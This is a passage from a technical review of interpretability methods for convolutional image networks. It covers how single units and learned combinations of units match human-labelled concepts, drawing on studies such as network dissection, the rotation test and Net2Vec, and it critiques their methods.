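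The weakest activation range has the highest IoU, and the two kinds of mask lead to nearly the same concepts there, but the labels are nearly uninformative. La Rosa and colleagues found that they were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and that the same few labels recurred across many units. The second and third columns of percentages therefore don't show that weak activations have clearer meanings.

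To find out why, they ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Every range got labels of this kind. They concluded that the search returns these labels by default when activations have no particular relation to any concept. They call a range with a default label "unspecialized".

Large masks can have a high IoU by chance. If a range covers 37 percent of all pixels and an unrelated formula covers 35 percent, they share about 13 percent of the pixels and together cover 59 percent, which gives an IoU of 0.22. This is the same as the actual average for the weakest range. A unit mask that covers 0.5 percent of pixels has an expected IoU of at most 0.005 with an unrelated label. An IoU of 0.07 for a small mask can therefore be much better evidence of a match than 0.22 for a large one.

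The results for DenseNet support this explanation. In the layer that La Rosa and colleagues examined, activations can be negative, so values near zero fall into the middle ranges instead of the lowest one. The IoUs below come from their own tests, which included colours in the concept list.

| Range | Unspecialized, ResNet-18 | IoU, ResNet-18 | Unspecialized, DenseNet-161 | IoU, DenseNet-161 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
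| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.11 |

In both networks, IoU is highest where default labels are most common, so an average over the five ranges is misleading. For the ResNet-18, that average is 0.15, compared with 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's method, but most of the advantage comes from the two lowest ranges. In the highest range, the IoU is 0.09.

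The ranges between the weakest and the strongest are more informative. In the ResNet-18, unit 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialization and observe that weaker activations often fall on the surroundings of the object that causes the strongest ones. The formula for unit 455's strongest activations alone is therefore too narrow a description of what the unit responds to.

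Other units respond to unrelated concepts in different activation ranges. Unit 368, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85 percent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their ranges, though they warn that this judgment is subjective. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the share at 31 percent, looking only at the strongest activations. K-means also sets the boundaries between ranges, and another way of grouping the activations could give different formulas.

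### How much the strongest activations matter

Ignoring weaker activations could be harmless if they had little effect on the network's answers. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of error, changed on each image. They averaged the two changes and took the size of the result, whether helpful or harmful, as the unit's effect on that image. They then added up the effects over the images with the highest average activation.

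| Images that activate the unit most | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block of layers | Share of effect, all units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 14% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

In the last block, an image in the top 0.2 percent of a unit's activations accounts for about ten times as much of the unit's effect as an average image, but together these top images account for only 2 percent of it. In the first layer, the strongest activations matter little more than any others. A label based on a unit's top 100 images, which make up 0.2 percent of this dataset, therefore leaves out most of what the unit does.

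The figures don't apply directly to network dissection, which keeps the top 0.5 percent of positions rather than images. Each image has 49 positions in the last block of a ResNet-50, so the top 0.5 percent of positions could be spread over as much as a quarter of the images. Network dissection may therefore capture more of a unit's effect than the first row suggests. The figures also count helpful and harmful effects alike, which gives weight to many small changes that might largely cancel out.

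Oikarinen and Weng propose replacing the logical formula with a weighted sum, such as

predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet)

where P is the probability that an image shows the concept. The probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A fitting procedure chooses up to ten concepts and their weights so that the sum predicts the unit's average activation on every image, strong or weak.

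The weights can show that a unit responds more strongly to some concepts than to others, which OR can't. Unit 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Its explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. A formula such as "snowmobile OR dog" would give the two concepts equal weight, and a label for only the strongest activations would omit the dogs. The clustered method could include both, but its five formulas may contain 15 concepts for one unit, which Oikarinen and Weng consider hard to understand.

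The explanations were tested by using them to predict activations on images not used in the fitting. For the ResNet-50, labels from network dissection had an average correlation of 0.12 with the real activations. Weighted sums reached 0.29 with existing labels and 0.38 with SigLIP. Part of this advantage is expected, because network dissection gives only one concept and doesn't try to predict weaker activations. But the extra concepts can't raise the score merely by fitting the original images more closely. The main comparison didn't include logical formulas, so it doesn't show whether weighted sums predict activations better than formulas do.

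Even the best explanations were far from complete. In another test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's activations with those its explanation predicted and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. A score of 1 means the loss was perfectly preserved, and 0 means the predictions did no better than using the unit's average activation for every image. Network dissection's labels scored 0.017 and weighted sums with SigLIP scored 0.073.

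Like CoSy, the method averages away the location of a unit's response, so a unit that responds only to snow could get a large weight for "ski" because skis usually appear in snowy pictures.

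## Whether single units are a special set of directions

The labels discussed so far each describe one unit. But a layer's activations at any location are a list of numbers, so a researcher could label weighted combinations of them instead. If random combinations matched concepts as well as single units do, there would be little reason to label units in particular.

### Directions and rotations

A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the special case with one nonzero weight. In a layer with only two units, for example, one could define two new directions:

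direction 1 = 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2

direction 2 = −0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2

Both directions have length 1, because the squares of each one's weights add up to 1, and they are at right angles to each other. Describing the layer by these two directions instead of the two units is a rotation, which is one kind of change of basis. Here is what the rotation does to three invented locations in an image.

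| Location | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 8 | −6 |
| Grass | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Dog with some grass | 10 | 5 | 11 | −2 |

Unit 1 separates dogs from grass, but activation along direction 1 is high for both. If the network had instead encoded dogs along direction 1, the rotation would have made the concept easier to find.

The rotation loses no information, because it can be undone. Unit 1 equals 0.8 × direction 1 − 0.6 × direction 2, which gives 8.8 + 1.2 = 10 for the last row. The next layer can also absorb the change into its weights. A filter that computes 2 × unit 1 − unit 2 gets 15 for the last row, and so does one that computes direction 1 − 2 × direction 2. In general, if f(x) is the layer's output for image x, g is the rest of the network and Q is the rotation, then

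g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x))

where Qᵀ undoes Q. The network gives the same answer for every image, although the values in the rotated layer are different.

The inverse rotation has to come before any step that treats units separately. For example, setting negative values to zero turns the rotated values 11 and −2 into 11 and 0, and undoing the rotation then gives 8.8 and 6.6 instead of the original 10 and 5. Such steps give individual units a special role in the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, treats this as a reason to analyze units individually, but adds that a network could still represent concepts along combinations of units, so experiments are needed to test whether it represents them along single units.

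### Random directions that look meaningful

An early experiment suggested that single units are not a special set of directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network had not seen in training and picked out those that most strongly activated a unit. They then did the same for random directions. They tested a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits and AlexNet.

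The images for a random direction had as much in common as the images for a unit. For the digits, the paper shows four rows of images for units and four for random directions. One unit seemed to respond to a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

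They judged the rows by eye, without scores or independent raters. Because there are only ten digits, the top images for almost any direction might well look alike. They acknowledge that the top images don't explain how a direction behaves on any other image. The early studies that labeled units by eye had the same weakness.

Zhou and colleagues later found a case where the top images were misleading. In AlexNet, one random combination of units looked like a consistent head detector in the images that activated it most strongly, but its IoU over all of Broden was lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

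### The rotation test

Network dissection made it possible to repeat the comparison with scores. Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. Under the first, most directions in a layer match some concept, and units match concepts only because they are directions too. A rotation would then change which concepts are matched but not the number of matches. Under the second, few directions match a concept, and training aligns concepts with individual units. A rotation would then reduce the number of matches.

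They used the 256 units in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on the scene categories of Places205. To get a random rotation, they filled a 256 × 256 grid with random numbers and adjusted its rows until each had length 1 and was at right angles to all the others. Each row gave the weights of one new direction. They ran network dissection on the 256 new directions exactly as they had on the units, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent, as mentioned earlier.

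The number of unique detectors declined steadily under partial rotations, Q^α, as α increased from 0 (units unchanged) to 1 (the full rotation).

In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both networks, and it fell further in the Places365 network, which started with more.

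The researchers also tested whether a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the layers of the Places365 network up to pool5 and retrained the rest from random weights, once with the original activations and once with rotated ones. Accuracy was 50.3 percent before retraining, 51.9 percent after retraining with the original activations, and 51.7 percent after retraining with the rotated ones. A layer can therefore lose most of its labeled directions and remain almost as useful for classifying scenes.

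### Batch normalization

Ordinary training may sometimes have a similar effect. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalization that had far fewer unique detectors than the standard version but was slightly more accurate, at 50.5 percent compared with 50.0.

Their tentative explanation is that batch normalization "whitens" the activations by evening out differences in scale between units. This might make it easy for the network to rotate its directions during training, similar to the random rotations they had applied themselves. They did not test this intuition. Full whitening would also remove correlations between units, whereas batch normalization only rescales each unit separately.

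Batch normalization doesn't always prevent units from matching concepts, since ResNet and DenseNet use it and had the largest number of unique detectors among the architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared. If batch normalization rotates concepts away from the units, some rotation should bring the lost detectors back.

### What follows from the rotation test

The argument has three premises:

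1. A rotation preserves everything that the layer computes.
2. If most directions matched concepts equally well, a rotated layer would have about as many unique detectors as the original.
3. The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer.

Most directions therefore don't match Broden's concepts as well as units do. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) summarizes the result this way, comparing units with random directions.

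The 80 percent figure may exaggerate the difference, because it is based on the number of detectors that pass a cut-off. If every detector in a layer had an IoU of 0.05, lowering each IoU by a quarter would put them all below the 0.04 cut-off and reduce the count to zero. But the number of detectors clearly falls, which contradicts what Szegedy and colleagues concluded from looking at top images.

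The second hypothesis, that training aligns concepts with individual units, goes further than this conclusion, and Bau and colleagues say only that their result is consistent with it. The result is also consistent with concepts whose directions are close to single units but not exactly aligned with them. For example, the best direction for "dog" might have a weight of 0.8 on one unit and small weights on many others. The similarity between two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their weights, so this unit has a similarity of 0.8 to the best direction. A random direction spreads its weight over all 256 units, and its similarity to the best direction is typically about 1/16, or 0.06. The unit would match dogs far better than random directions do, even though a better direction exists.

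Partial rotations can't rule this out either. A 256-dimensional space can rotate in 32,640 independent ways, one for each pair of units. A small random rotation would almost certainly miss the few that bring the directions closer to the concepts, so the count could decline steadily even if some other small rotation would raise it.

The test is also not evidence that every concept has its own unit, which would be impossible in a layer with fewer units than Broden has concepts.

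### Searching for better directions

To test whether other directions match concepts better than units do, researchers have to search for those directions. They can train a direction to recognize each annotated concept. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, instead search for a rotation of the whole layer without using labels.

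They start from the observation that an image patch usually shows only a few of the many possible concepts. A patch of a red car shows "car" and "red" but not "plane", "sky" or "white". If each direction matched a concept, only a few directions should be active for any one patch. Their method begins with the units and gradually rotates them to meet four goals:

- Each patch activates only a few directions.
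- At least one direction responds to each patch with high confidence.
- Each direction is active on some minimum share of the patches.
- A wide margin separates the patches that activate a direction from those that don't.

The third goal turned out to be essential. Without it, the learned directions had much lower total scores than the units.

Doumanoglou and colleagues learned the directions from one part of Broden's images, ignoring the labels. They then used network dissection to name the directions on the same images and measured each label's IoU on a separate part. They report two scores, both averaged over all possible IoU cut-offs to avoid choosing one. The first equals the sum of the IoUs of all the directions. The second is the sum of the best IoU for each distinct label, so another dog detector raises it only if its IoU is higher than that of every other dog detector.

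On the first score, the learned directions did clearly better than the units in both main test networks, a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and a VGG-16 with batch normalization trained on ImageNet. On the second, they did clearly better in the ResNet but about as well as the units in the VGG. The paper also reports improvements for an AlexNet and a GoogLeNet.

A rotation keeps all directions at right angles to one another, which may be too strict. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that right angles suit unrelated concepts, such as "car" and "red", but not related ones, such as "car" and "car wheel". For comparison, they also trained directions on labels. The average angle between two of these directions was 86 degrees in the ResNet and 88 in the VGG, but the closest pairs were 46 and 58 degrees apart, respectively. The averages are weak support for right angles, because random directions in a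 layer of 512 units are also nearly at right angles.

### Direction pairs

The later method in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) no longer requires the directions to be at right angles. It learns two directions for each concept. The decoding direction is used to read from the activations whether a patch shows the concept, and the encoding direction describes how the activations change when the concept is present. Network dissection labels only the decoding direction.

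The method also uses the layers above the one under study. It is based on the assumption that if the activations leave the presence of every concept uncertain, the network's prediction should be uncertain too. The search shifts the activations towards the point where the outputs of all the concept detectors are uncertain, and favours directions for which this shift makes the network's prediction uncertain.

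The two versions differ in how they shift the activations. The table compares the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 with 512 directions from the version that shifts the activations only along the encoding directions. A detector is again a direction with an IoU above 0.04.

| Category | Detectors, units | Concepts, units | Detectors, learned | Concepts, learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
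| Object | 107 | 43 | 128 | 66 |
| Scene | 269 | 135 | 236 | 165 |
| Part | 11 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Material | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Texture | 26 | 17 | 27 | 22 |
| Colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 414 | 204 | 407 | 269 |

The learned set has slightly fewer detectors but covers about a third more concepts, because fewer of its detectors share a label.

The two sets use different thresholds, however. A unit's mask contains its top 0.5 percent of activations, while each direction's threshold is learned along with the direction. Since the size of a mask limits its IoU, a better threshold could raise the score of a direction that is no better than a unit. Average precision avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold once the label is chosen. It ranks all patches by how strongly they activate a direction and measures how close to the top the patches showing the labeled concept are.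 The next table lists average precision for five networks, along with the sum of the best IoU for each distinct label. The learned directions in the table come from the other version, which shifts the activations without that restriction.

| Network | Directions in each set | Average precision, units | Average precision, learned | IoU over distinct labels, units | IoU over distinct labels, learned |
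| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 18.7 | 37.8 |
| EfficientNet | 1,280 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 14.3 | 32.1 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 16.6 | 33.0 |

The learned directions score higher in every network, but in VGG-16 the difference is small. Batch normalization might explain this by rotating concepts away from the units, since the other four networks all use it and the original design of VGG-16 doesn't. But the VGG-16 in the 2023 study did have batch normalization, and a learned rotation hardly increased the variety of its labels. The networks also differ in many other ways, so the explanation is unproven.

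Allowing directions that are not at right angles accounts for only part of the improvement. Doumanoglou and colleagues also learned sets of directions at right angles to each other for three of the networks, each with an eighth fewer directions than the layer has units. In all three networks, ResNet-18, EfficientNet and ResNet-50, these sets had a higher average precision and a higher score over distinct labels than the units did. In ResNet-18, the two scores were 0.47 and 26.4. Units are therefore better than random directions but, on these measures, not the best available set, even among sets of directions at right angles.

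Not every systematic alternative does better than units. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, produced 180 detectors for only 63 concepts in the ResNet-18, and 125 of the detectors had texture labels. This may be partly due to the threshold, because the PCA masks contained the top 20 percent of activations, and large masks tend to get generic labels.

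A sparse autoencoder can also find directions. It learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a list of values, only a few of which are active at a time, and it can learn more directions than the layer has units. The 2025 comparison included PCA and another classical method but no sparse autoencoder, so it can't show whether sparse autoencoders find better directions than the classical methods.

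### Do the labels favour one side?

Gaps in Broden's vocabulary affect both single units and learned combinations of units, so its labels may put either at a disadvantage. Doumanoglou and colleagues suspect that the gaps work against methods that learn directions without labels, since nothing ties those directions to the annotators' vocabulary, but the same is true of single units.

Other features of the comparison favour the learned directions. They were fitted to Broden images, while the units were trained on other datasets. The evaluation images were separate but came from the same collections as the fitting images, and probably shared their peculiarities. The search also selects for directions that are rarely active on the same patch. Annotators rarely give one patch two object names, so the method should do well on Broden's object labels even if the network's activations are organized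 differently.

One of the tests in the 2025 study doesn't use the labels. For each direction, Doumanoglou and colleagues took 100 images with the most confident responses, cropped them to the active region, and used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to measure how different the crops were. In all five networks, the crops for the learned directions were more alike than those for units. In VGG-16, where the labels showed little difference, the average distance was 7.50 for units and 6.95 for learned directions. This suggests that the advantage of the learned directions doesn't come only from Broden's vocabulary. But the test covers only the strongest responses, as Szegedy and colleagues' did, and it measures similarity with a model instead of asking people.

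A direction that matches labels more closely also doesn't necessarily matter more to the network's predictions. When Doumanoglou and colleagues shifted activations along each direction, the ResNet-18's predictions responded somewhat less consistently to the learned directions than to the units, with average scores of 0.61 and 0.69 out of 1. In VGG-16, the learned directions scored higher, at 0.91 compared with 0.87 for the units.

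In the ResNet-18, the average unit or learned direction detected only about a fifth of the patches that showed the concept it was labeled with. When Doumanoglou and colleagues counted a patch as detected if any learned direction with the same label was active, the share of patches detected rose from 20 to 35 percent, while the share of detections that were correct fell from 81 to 73 percent. Different directions with the same label therefore respond to partly different instances of the concept.

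## Recognizing concepts from weighted combinations of filters

Doumanoglou and colleagues mostly searched for new directions without specifying which concepts to find. Other researchers start from a concept that people have annotated, such as "dog", and look for the combination of units that recognizes it best. If the combination does much better than the best single unit, the concept is probably spread over several units, although other things can also widen the gap.

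### How many units a class needs

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) looked for "grandmother cells" in AlexNet. In neuroscience, a grandmother cell is one that responds only to something very specific, such as the face of one's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. The images that activate a unit most don't show how many cats it misses, so Agrawal and colleagues computed each unit's average precision over all their images.

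The researchers cropped objects of 20 classes from the PASCAL photo collection and recorded the highest activation of each of the 256 conv5 units for each object. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a unit that resembled a grandmother cell.

They then counted how many units it takes to recognize each class. They trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. For nine of the classes, the table shows how many units it took to reach 50 and 90 percent of the full classifier's average precision.

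| Class | Units for 50% | Units for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Over all 20 classes, the median number of units needed was 10 to reach half of the full score and 40 to reach 90 percent. Dogs needed two units to reach half and 30 to reach 90 percent, so whether their encoding in this layer counts as distributed depends on which threshold is used.

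These counts are rough and may be too high. Agrawal and colleagues tried no sizes between 50 and 80 or between 80 and 100, so a class listed at 80 may need only 51. The units with the largest weights may also not be the best set. Two units that respond to the same dogs may both rank high even though the second adds little, so a better set might be smaller.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the top 50 units for each class and found little overlap between classes, except for related ones. They take this as further evidence of a distributed encoding. In the 1986 definition by Hinton and colleagues, however, each element of a distributed representation helps represent many things, and the small overlap is evidence against that part of the definition. Some sharing was unavoidable, since choosing 50 units for each of 20 classes means making 1,000 selections from only 256 units, or about four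 per unit.

### Combining units to find parts

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari tested whether units detect parts of objects, such as wheels and paws. They used 105 annotated parts from 16 object classes and an AlexNet fine-tuned to detect objects. They treated each peak in a unit's activation map as a guess at the part's location. A conv5 activation depends on a large square of the image, so for each unit and part they trained a correction that moved and resized the square to fit the part. A guess counted as correct if the corrected box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the annotated one.

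For each part, they then chose a set of units using a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly mixes and mutates its best candidates. The set's guesses were the combined guesses of all its units. The table gives the average precision in conv5, out of 100, averaged over the 105 parts.

| Units used for each part | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
| Best single unit | 19.0 |
| Set chosen by the search (19 units on average) | 24.2 |
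| Same number of units, chosen by individual score | 18.8 |
| All 256 units | 9.2 |

The units with the best individual scores often respond to the same wheels, so combining them adds mostly false positives. The search chose units that complement each other, and 57 percent of those units were not among the top units by individual score. Ranking units by their individual scores for a concept is therefore a poor way to find units that work well together.

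The benefit of combining units varied widely. One unit detected people's heads with an average precision of 58.2, and the search found no set that did better. For cows' heads, a set of 34 units raised average precision from 24.6 to 41.7. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because there were an enormous number of possible sets to choose from and the sets appear to have been scored on the same images used to choose them.

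Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30, the level at which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say a part "emerges" in the network. Most of these parts were large or distinctive, such as torsos, heads and wheels. For 71 parts, some set of units found more than half of the examples, but often with many false alarms.

### One learned weight per unit

Using all 256 units gave the worst result because each unit's guesses counted equally. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec instead learns a weight for every unit in the layer, and a weight can be small or negative. The method uses network dissection's threshold, T_k, for each unit k. The predicted mask for a concept in image x is

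M(x; w) = σ( Σ w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k] )

The sum runs over all the units in the layer. The square bracket is 1 where unit k's activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the mask if this number is above 0.5, which happens whenever the sum is positive. The list of weights, w, is the concept vector. A single unit's mask is the special case where that unit's weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

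Here is an invented example with three units and the concept "dog". Unit A responds to dogs' heads, unit B to the fur of dogs and cats, and unit C to cats. Their weights are 1.5, 0.8 and −1.2.

| Location | Pixels | A | B | C | Sum | σ(sum) | In the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog's head | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.91 | yes |
| Dog's back | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 | yes |
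| Cat's back | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.40 | no |
| Grass | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | no |

Unit A alone has an IoU of 20/60, or 0.33, with "dog", and unit B alone has 60/100, or 0.60. With all three units, the mask matches the dog exactly. The improvement over B comes entirely from unit C, because A and B together cover the same pixels as B alone. But unit C never responds to dogs, so its own IoU with "dog" is 0 and network dissection would never give it that label.

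The example also shows a limit of the formula. It has no constant term, so any active unit with a positive weight can put a pixel in the mask if no unit with a negative weight is active there. So although the formula can exclude cats, it can't require two units to be active together.

Fong and Vedaldi fitted these weights for the 682 concepts in Broden that have pixel-level outlines. They also fitted weights for a second task, deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, which needs no outlines and covers 1,189 concepts:

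f(x) = σ( b + Σ w_k · mean of A_k(x) )

This formula uses the average of each activation map without a threshold, and it includes a constant, b. For each concept, half of the test images contain it, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

### What the learned weights achieved

In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the learned weights did at least as well as a single unit for most concepts in every convolutional layer. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which this was true, measured on images that Fong and Vedaldi had not used to fit the weights.

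| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| conv2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| conv3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| conv4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| conv5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

The segmentation figures fall with depth, but the classification figures don't. This suggests that the fall is due to the segmentation task rather than to more concepts having their own unit in later layers, although the larger number of object detectors in conv5 supports the second explanation.

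Fong and Vedaldi traced most of the failures to concepts that had few examples or covered little of the image. In segmentation, the weights usually failed on concepts with 10 to 100 training images or on objects that covered less than 1 percent of the image. In classification, the weights failed on 133 concepts at conv5, and 103 of these had at most 20 training images showing the concept. 256 weights fitted to so few examples can easily capture accidental patterns, so these failures are weak evidence that a single unit fully represents the concept.

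For small objects, the way Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights may be part of the problem. They made a small concept's pixels count for more, to keep the concept from having too little effect on the fit. If a concept covers 1 percent of its images on average, each of its pixels counts 99 times as much as a background pixel. Training then favors including any pixel with more than a 1 percent chance of showing the concept. The resulting mask could be much larger than the object, which would give a low IoU even if the layer contains enough information to outline the object well.

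To find out how many conv5 units a concept needs, they ranked the units by the size of their weights and refitted the weights for only the top-ranked ones. Average segmentation performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, most categories stopped improving by 50 units, and scenes came close to their best at around 15.

Segmentation of parts and materials was best with eight units and got worse as more were added. A larger set of units can always reproduce a smaller one by giving the extra units a weight of zero, so the decline must come from how the weights were fitted rather than from the layer. A better training procedure might benefit from more than eight units.

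The same pattern appeared in VGG-16, GoogLeNet and five self-supervised networks. Learned weights improved scores by a factor of two to four in networks trained on human labels and five to six in self-supervised networks. These factors must refer to segmentation, since an accuracy that starts at 50 percent can at most double. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that self-supervised networks encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way.

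This could explain why network dissection found so few object detectors in self-supervised networks, because some of the missing concepts may be present in combinations of units. But a relative increase can also be large because the starting score was low. A rise from 0.02 to 0.11 is more than fivefold, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 is only threefold but results in a much better mask.

### Images that the best unit misses

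Even the best single unit for a concept scores 0 on many images that contain it. Fong and Vedaldi show this for "dog" and "train" and explain that often none of the unit's activations exceeded the threshold.

To show typical results instead of the best ones, they sorted the images that scored above 0 and displayed one from each tenth of the list. With learned weights, most of the masks for dogs and airplanes were informative even near the bottom of the list, while the best single unit's masks made sense only nearer the top.

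### Units that are best for many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each unit was best for. About 15 percent of conv1 units were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. In most layers, a substantial share of units were not best for any concept.

Some units had to be best for several concepts, because there are more concepts than units and every concept has a best unit, even if the match is poor. The average conv1 unit was best for 10.7 concepts in segmentation and 18.6 in classification. The counts of 20 and 30 are therefore less than twice the average, and they don't show that a unit responds strongly to that many concepts. A unit that is never the best may still be useful, because it could be second-best for many concepts or, like unit C in the example, help exclude something.

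A shared unit may also respond to something that its concepts have in common. Unit 66, which responds to animal torsos, is one example. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a unit that is harder to explain, which responds to car wheels, cow legs, and cat paws. They suggest that the three may share some pattern that people don't notice. For instance, all three are where the object touches the ground.

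### Why combinations score higher

A learned weighted combination of units could do better than a single unit even if the network didn't spread concepts over several units. One reason is that a single unit's mask covers only 0.5 percent of all positions in Broden, while the masks of several units together can cover much more.

The threshold's limit on mask size matters most for colours. The average colour covers about 9 percent of the pixels in Broden, so a single unit's mask can't have an IoU above about 0.06 with it, and at least 18 such masks are needed to cover it. The high number of units for colours, 128, is therefore at least partly a result of the threshold. With a lower threshold, a single unit might have an IoU well above 0.06.

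Objects are less affected. The average object in Broden appears in 491 images, and 0.5 percent of the dataset equals the area of about 300 images, so a single unit's mask is large enough to cover most objects if it falls in the right places. Classification uses no threshold, so it is not affected, and learned weights still did at least as well as a single unit for 88.1 percent of the concepts at conv5.

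The classification comparison has a different weakness. Fong and Vedaldi chose the single unit with the largest weight in the full combination, then fitted a new weight and constant for it, but another unit might classify better alone. The size of a weight also depends on the unit's usual activations. A unit whose activations are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same influence, so the ranking may favour units with small activations. Testing all 256 units separately would give a fairer comparison.

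A combination can also outperform a single unit simply because it has more weights. A fit with 256 weights can choose any single unit, so the best combination can never do worse than the best unit on the images used for fitting. Scoring on other images guards against accidental patterns, but many units weakly related to dogs might still add up to a good dog detector. Fitting weights to an untrained network would show how much the extra weights help without any learned concepts. A rotated layer would be another useful comparison, because only a combination of units could undo the rotation.

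The segmentation scores don't penalize a "dog" mask for marking sheep in a picture without dogs, and the fit also leaves out such pictures. In the example above, unit C would get a negative weight only if some of the dog photographs also showed cats. A good segmentation score for "dog" therefore shows that the weights separate dogs from their usual surroundings, which is easier than separating them from everything else.

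Classification does include images without the concept, but it can use the surroundings as evidence. The concept vectors suggest that this happens. Fong and Vedaldi measured how similar the vectors were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In segmentation, the closest vectors to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73), which look like dogs. In classification, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65), which appear in the same pictures as dogs. The classification vector for "bedroom" was very close to the one for "headboard" (0.90), so the classifier may recognize bedrooms mostly by their beds.

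Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept vectors. The closest concept to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", which makes sense, but the similarity was only 0.17. The highest similarity among 682 random directions in a layer of 256 units would typically be about as large. The ranking is more convincing than the similarity, because "sky" is unlikely to come first by chance. However, we can't tell from a few selected examples how often such sums work.

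### Single units as a guide to the combination

Single-unit labels still have some use despite these results. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared every unit's IoU with its weight in the combination, treating negative weights as zero. They then counted the concepts for which IoU and weight were significantly correlated (p < 0.01).

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
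| Concepts with a significant correlation | 47% | 69% | 81% | 79% | 82% |

From conv3 on, a unit that overlaps well with dogs tends to have a large weight in the "dog" combination. Fong and Vedaldi propose using either the unit's overlap (IoU) or its weight to estimate how much it contributes to the concept. For example, if the best unit has an IoU of 0.10 and the combination has 0.30, the unit accounts for a third of the combination's score.

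The percentages are a poor measure of how strong the correlations are. With 256 units, a correlation of about 0.16 is significant at this level, but it would explain less than 3 percent of the variation in the weights. Counting negative weights as zero also removes units such as C, which contribute to the combination without overlapping the concept. So a high IoU is good evidence that a unit helps to recognize a concept, but a low IoU is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

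### Reading out a concept and using it

Fong and Vedaldi trained their weights on human labels after the network itself had been trained. The weights show that a simple formula can recover the concept from the layer, but not that the network's later layers combine the units in the same way, or at all. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that linear probes, the general name for classifiers of this kind, can detect that a model encodes a concept but not that the model uses it.

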